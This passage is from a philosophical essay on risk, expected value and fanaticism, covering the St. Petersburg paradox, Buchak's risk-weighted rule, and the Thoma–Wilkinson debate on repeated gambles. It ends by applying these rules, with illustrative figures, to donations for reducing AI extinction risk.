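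This two-stage rule violates independence. A lottery might give the colleague an 8 percent chance of being committed to the single toss and a 92 percent chance of nothing. His chance of losing is only 4 percent, so the lottery passes the test, and its expected gain of $4 makes it better than refusing. He would therefore accept a small chance of having to play a bet that he refuses to play outright. Anyone who defends him on these grounds has to explain why he should accept a 4 percent chance of losing $100 for an equal chance of winning $200, but refuse the same stakes when each chance is 50 percent.

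### What the axioms leave open

Rejecting expected utility means rejecting at least one of its axioms, and some are easier to give up than others. The mathematician Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires a preference between every pair of gambles, including ones nobody will ever face, as the completeness axiom demands. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for £10. Many people deny this, yet, as Stefánsson observes, they would cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Someone sympathetic to Lopes would most naturally reject independence, as Lara Buchak does in her theory of risk-weighted expected utility.

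The axioms also don't determine how much utility a given amount of money has. They allow a person to value every dollar equally, but also to have Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function or one that jumps sharply at $64. Lopes is therefore right that they give no general reason to maximize expected value on a single play. Expected value is a good guide when the stakes are small enough that each dollar matters about equally, but a poor one for someone about to spend her savings on a St. Petersburg ticket.

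In *Between Hope and Fear*, Lopes made a different complaint about utility curves. She argued that in Bernoulli's theory, a cautious choice reflects only how people experience quantities and has nothing to do with risk, much as the difference between one pound and two feels larger than the difference between ten and eleven. This is a fair criticism of Bernoulli's psychology, but it has less force against von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose utilities come from choices between gambles and so already reflect the person's caution. Those utilities describe that caution without explaining it, however, and Lopes wanted an explanation.

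The version of the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2^n units of utility is harder to fit into the theory, because continuity excludes it. Suppose a person gives the game infinite expected utility. She prefers the game to a sure $2, and a sure $2 to a sure $1, so continuity requires some mixture of the game and $1 to be exactly as good as $2. But any positive chance of the game makes the mixture infinitely valuable, and a zero chance leaves her with $1, so no such mixture exists.

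The axioms allow utility to rise without limit if they cover only gambles with a finite number of possible prizes. If they also cover games like this one, utility must have an upper limit, because otherwise Menger's larger prizes would make the expected utility infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could reject continuity when offered the game, but she would lose the theorem that justifies maximizing expected utility. If she keeps all the axioms, the game is worth only a finite amount of utility to her, and she has no reason to give up everything she owns for one play.

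## One-off choices with enormous stakes, fanaticism and AI risk

Lopes's objection applies to gambles played once, and these may be rarer than they seem. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma argues that almost every risky choice is one of many that a person makes over a lifetime. Someone who keeps this in mind will treat small gambles much as expected value recommends, even if she starts out cautious.

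### Small gambles over a lifetime

Thoma's target is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that lets a chooser give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. To apply it, start with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, add the extra utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², so a one-half chance of doing better counts as only a quarter. If each dollar is worth the same to her, Samuelson's bet (win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss) has a value of

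−$100 + (½)² × $300 = −$25,

and she refuses it.

Since p² is the chance that two independent plays both do at least that well, this person values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two plays, which is only $3 for the St. Petersburg game. But if the prizes quadruple with each toss instead of doubling, the value is infinite again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak acknowledges that larger prizes bring the paradox back.

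The worse of two long series of bets is usually not much worse than average, so this person is more willing to take a bet when it is repeated. Two of Samuelson's bets are worth −$12.50 to her, three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth about $4,150, not far below their expected value of $5,000.

Thoma applies this to commuting. Cycling always takes the same time, while the train may be early or late. If the stakes match those of Samuelson's bet, a commuter who plans two mornings together will cycle on both, but if she plans three together, she will take the train every time. She will commute for years, so she has no good reason to stop at two or three. If she picks the best plan for her whole life and sticks to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice, her caution about small gambles nearly disappears.

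### Where the lifetime argument fails

Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* with a choice between two charities. A $50 donation to the first is certain to cure one person of blindness. The same donation to the second has a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people and otherwise does nothing. The risky donation has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures, but a cautious donor may prefer the certain cure.

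If her utility is the square root of the number of people cured, she would have to face this choice more than 2,500 times before she should take the risk every time. With a logarithmic function, she would have to face it about 5,000 times. With an exponential function, for which past results don't affect her attitude to the next gamble, no number of repetitions is enough.

Wilkinson says the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² agrees with expected value after only 11 donations, but this is a mistake. Eleven safe donations cure 11 people. Eleven risky ones have about a 10 percent chance of curing anyone, and their risk-weighted value is about 1.1 cures. Over n donations, the risky charity's expected advantage is 0.01 × n cures, while the penalty for risk is about 5.7 × √n. The advantage overtakes the penalty at roughly 321,000 donations, or one a day for almost 900 years. The correction helps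 Wilkinson's case because it means even more donations are needed before the rule agrees with expected value.

Other gambles can take the place of repetitions. Wilkinson proves that if enough independent gambles follow a choice, both the risk-weighted rule and most forms of expected utility will rank the option with the higher expected value first. But the number of gambles needed grows with the stakes. Suppose the choice is between curing a million people for certain and a 1 percent chance of curing 101 million, and that 10,000 coin flips follow, each curing two people or nobody. With r(p) = p², the coin flips are too small to change the ranking, and the safe plan is worth about 1,010,000 cures while the risky plan is worth about 20,000.

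Wilkinson's real examples include Harry Truman's decision about using nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to work on new breeds of wheat. Another is an elderly philanthropist's decision about her will. At least if she judges each choice by what still lies ahead, she has few gambles left to average out the risk. Thoma thinks a theory that agrees with expected value about small stakes is no real alternative to it. Wilkinson answers that the rare choices with the highest stakes are the ones a moral theory most needs to get right. That seems correct to me, and it means Lopes's objection applies to fewer but more important cases.

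### When repetition makes a bet worse

Repetition doesn't always favor expected value. In "Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism" (2022), episode 145 of *Conversations with Tyler*, the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided that the second Earth really doubled the total value. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

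Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. If the world starts with a value of 1, its expected value after ten rounds is 1.22, but the chance that anything survives is 0.12 percent. After a hundred rounds, expected value is about 7.2 and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10^30. Maximizing expected value means playing another round every time, but someone who never stops is certain to destroy everything.

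The law of large numbers doesn't help here because each round stakes everything won so far. If 10,000 separate worlds each played one round, gains in some would offset losses in others, and the total value would have about a 98 percent chance of rising. But when one world plays many rounds, a single loss wipes out all earlier gains and ends the game.

Lopes's original proposal also does badly here. Playing one round gives a 51 percent chance of coming out ahead, while refusing gives none. Someone who judged each round separately by that chance would keep playing, like Bankman-Fried. Giving extra weight to the worst outcome works better. With r(p) = p², one round is worth 2 × 0.51² = 0.52, about half the value of the world as it is.

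### One play and tiny probabilities

A single round of Cowen's game is a one-off choice with a better than even chance of success. Seat belts differ on both counts, because one car journey has a tiny chance of a fatal crash but people make many journeys. If a belt prevents death on one trip in a million, it has about a 5 percent chance of saving the life of someone who makes 50,000 trips. As *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues, wearing a belt makes sense because it reduces this overall risk, so the example does not show that people should make large sacrifices for an isolated one-in-a-million chance of something enormous.

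The hardest cases for expected value are one-off gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor with $2,000. She can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, so expected value favors it even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

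Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism whenever goods can increase in value without limit, even if no prize is infinite. If the chance of winning is p, the gamble has the higher expected value when the prize is worth more than 1/p times the sure good. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of plays, so "it happens only once" is at best part of an objection to fanaticism.

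### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

A more direct response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. Bradley Monton defends this approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death.

The naturalist Buffon made a similar proposal in 1777. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores his roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the next day, and he used that figure as his threshold. The first 13 rows of the St. Petersburg table have probabilities above this threshold, so the game is worth about $13. But a man who ignored this risk every day for a year would be ignoring a 3.5 percent chance of death.

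Nicholas Smith's version lets the threshold vary from one gamble to another, so that nobody has to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million risks. Decision theory tells people to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that no decision requires infinite precision, so people may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. Someone who counts them and pays a fortune for one St. Petersburg ticket doesn't violate Smith's principle.

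Smith's view also limits fanaticism less than it first appears to. As Wilkinson notes, Smith prefers a version in which the threshold for any gamble with finitely many outcomes lies below the smallest probability in it. That gives the St. Petersburg game a finite price, but unlike Monton's proposal, it doesn't rule out giving up a sure good for a 1 in 10^100 chance of one huge prize.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Yoaav Isaacs's objection that Smith's principle, together with a consistency condition Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take any amount of risk for almost no reward. Suppose a man ignores probabilities below one in a million, and pressing a button pays him a dollar but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing him. He presses it. If he reasons the same way a million times, he has about a 39 percent chance of dying. He can avoid this by judging the presses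 as a single plan, as Thoma recommends, but then he needs a principled way to decide which risks belong together.

An outcome's probability also depends on how finely outcomes are described. Every order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a person who ignored all improbable outcomes would have to ignore every possible order. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of a gamble's range of results, except to break ties. But this has the odd consequence that creating one life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep leads either to fanatical verdicts or to intransitive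 preferences.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes the more modest argument that there are sometimes good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero, because the evidence is often too imprecise to determine them. Hardly anyone could tell whether the positronium research has a chance of 10^-20 or 10^-40. This is a good reason to distrust precise calculations about speculative projects, but it doesn't apply to the St. Petersburg game, where every probability is known exactly.

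### The price of rejecting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show why fanaticism, which they call recklessness, is hard to avoid. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then offers further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. But after 50,000 trades, the man will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

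Only three kinds of theory are possible. On a reckless theory, one should take every trade in some series like this one. On a timid theory, one should refuse a trade somewhere along the way, even though it barely lowers the chance of success and the prize could be arbitrarily large. On the remaining theories, each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first, which violates transitivity.

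Lopes's ideas fall into the same categories. If the man always chooses the option more likely to leave him better off, he accepts every trade, because whenever the old ticket would have paid, the new one has a 99.9 percent chance of paying too. Yet he prefers the first ticket to the last, so his preferences are intransitive. If he instead maximizes his chance of reaching a fixed aspiration level of one year, he refuses the first trade, which is timid. It would be hard to justify either rule on the grounds that he has only one life, since every theory has to account for that fact.

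Buchak's rule is reckless unless utility has an upper limit. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as one in a trillion, so the prize must be a million times larger than expected utility would require, but a large enough prize always makes the gamble worth taking. An upper limit on utility, as in Cramér's first solution to the St. Petersburg game, prevents recklessness but has strange implications even at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, raising the prize to 10^80 years would not make up for one more second of misery on tails.

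Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than its alternatives. He adds that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance is 1 in a million. But Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and defends a more moderate view. Russell (2023) finds that general versions of some plausible principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions support it, and that all the consistent views are very strange.

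Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility would be better than every prize it could give, so a player would always want to swap her winnings for another play. I don't think anyone has found a view without uncomfortable implications here, and appealing to the short run doesn't provide one.

### What the rules imply about AI

These philosophers argue mostly from examples about charities, extra years of life and offers from the devil. Applying their rules to AI requires further assumptions, and the numbers that follow are only illustrations.

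People disagree greatly about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10 percent, which is not a tiny probability, and another puts it at 0.001 percent, which is below Buffon's threshold.

However, the chance of a catastrophe differs from the chance that a particular act prevents it. Suppose a safety program would halve the risk of extinction, and one donor's gift has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the program goes ahead. If the risk is 10 percent, the program has a 5 percent chance of preventing extinction, but the gift has only a 1 in 20 million chance. If the risk is 0.001 percent, the gift's chance is 1 in 200 billion. The table gives the value of the program and of the gift under several rules, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

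| Rule | Program, 10% risk | Program, 0.001% risk | Gift, 10% risk | Gift, 0.001% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 400 million lives | 40,000 | 400 | 0.04 |
| Risk-weighted (p²), applied to how many people survive | 740 million | 80,000 | 720 | 0.08 |
| Risk-weighted (p²), applied to how many lives the act saves | 20 million | 0.2 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |
| Ignore extinction if its chance is below 1 in 10,000 | 400 million | 0 | 400 | 0 |
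| Ignore the act's effect if its chance is below 1 in 10,000 | 400 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the donor could save ten lives for certain with the same money. If she accepts the 10 percent estimate, expected value favors the gift to AI safety. Caution strengthens the case for that gift if she cares about how things go for the world, because it makes preventing the worst outcome, extinction, more valuable. But if she cares about her own gift doing some good, caution makes the AI safety gift nearly worthless.

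I think it is better to be cautious about how the world turns out than about whether one's own contribution makes a difference. If a million donors each ignored their own small chance of making a difference, a program they all thought worthwhile would go unfunded. People reason about seat belts in the same way, giving more weight to the overall risk than to the risk on one trip.

Thoma's argument from a lifetime of choices is little help to a donor who cares about the difference she herself makes. Repeated gifts to the same program are not independent gambles, because they all depend on whether AI is dangerous and whether the program works. Extinction would also be too large a loss for her other choices to offset.

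An aspiration level can also favor either choice. A donor who wants a high chance of saving somebody should choose the ten certain lives. A donor whose only target is human survival should choose the AI program even if the risk is 0.001 percent, since saving ten people from malaria does almost nothing for that target. She would accept a 1 in 200 billion chance of success without appealing to expected value.

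For a donor who follows expected value, fanaticism is a problem mainly at the lower estimate of the risk. A gift that saves an expected 0.04 lives is clearly worse than saving ten if she counts only people alive today, but it is better if she also counts future people and extinction would prevent more than about 2 trillion lives. Her decision then depends on a very small probability that she can hardly estimate and on a future population that may never exist. At a 10 percent risk, she doesn't need to count future people to justify the gift, and the case for the whole program depends on neither fanaticism nor a long run of similar choices.
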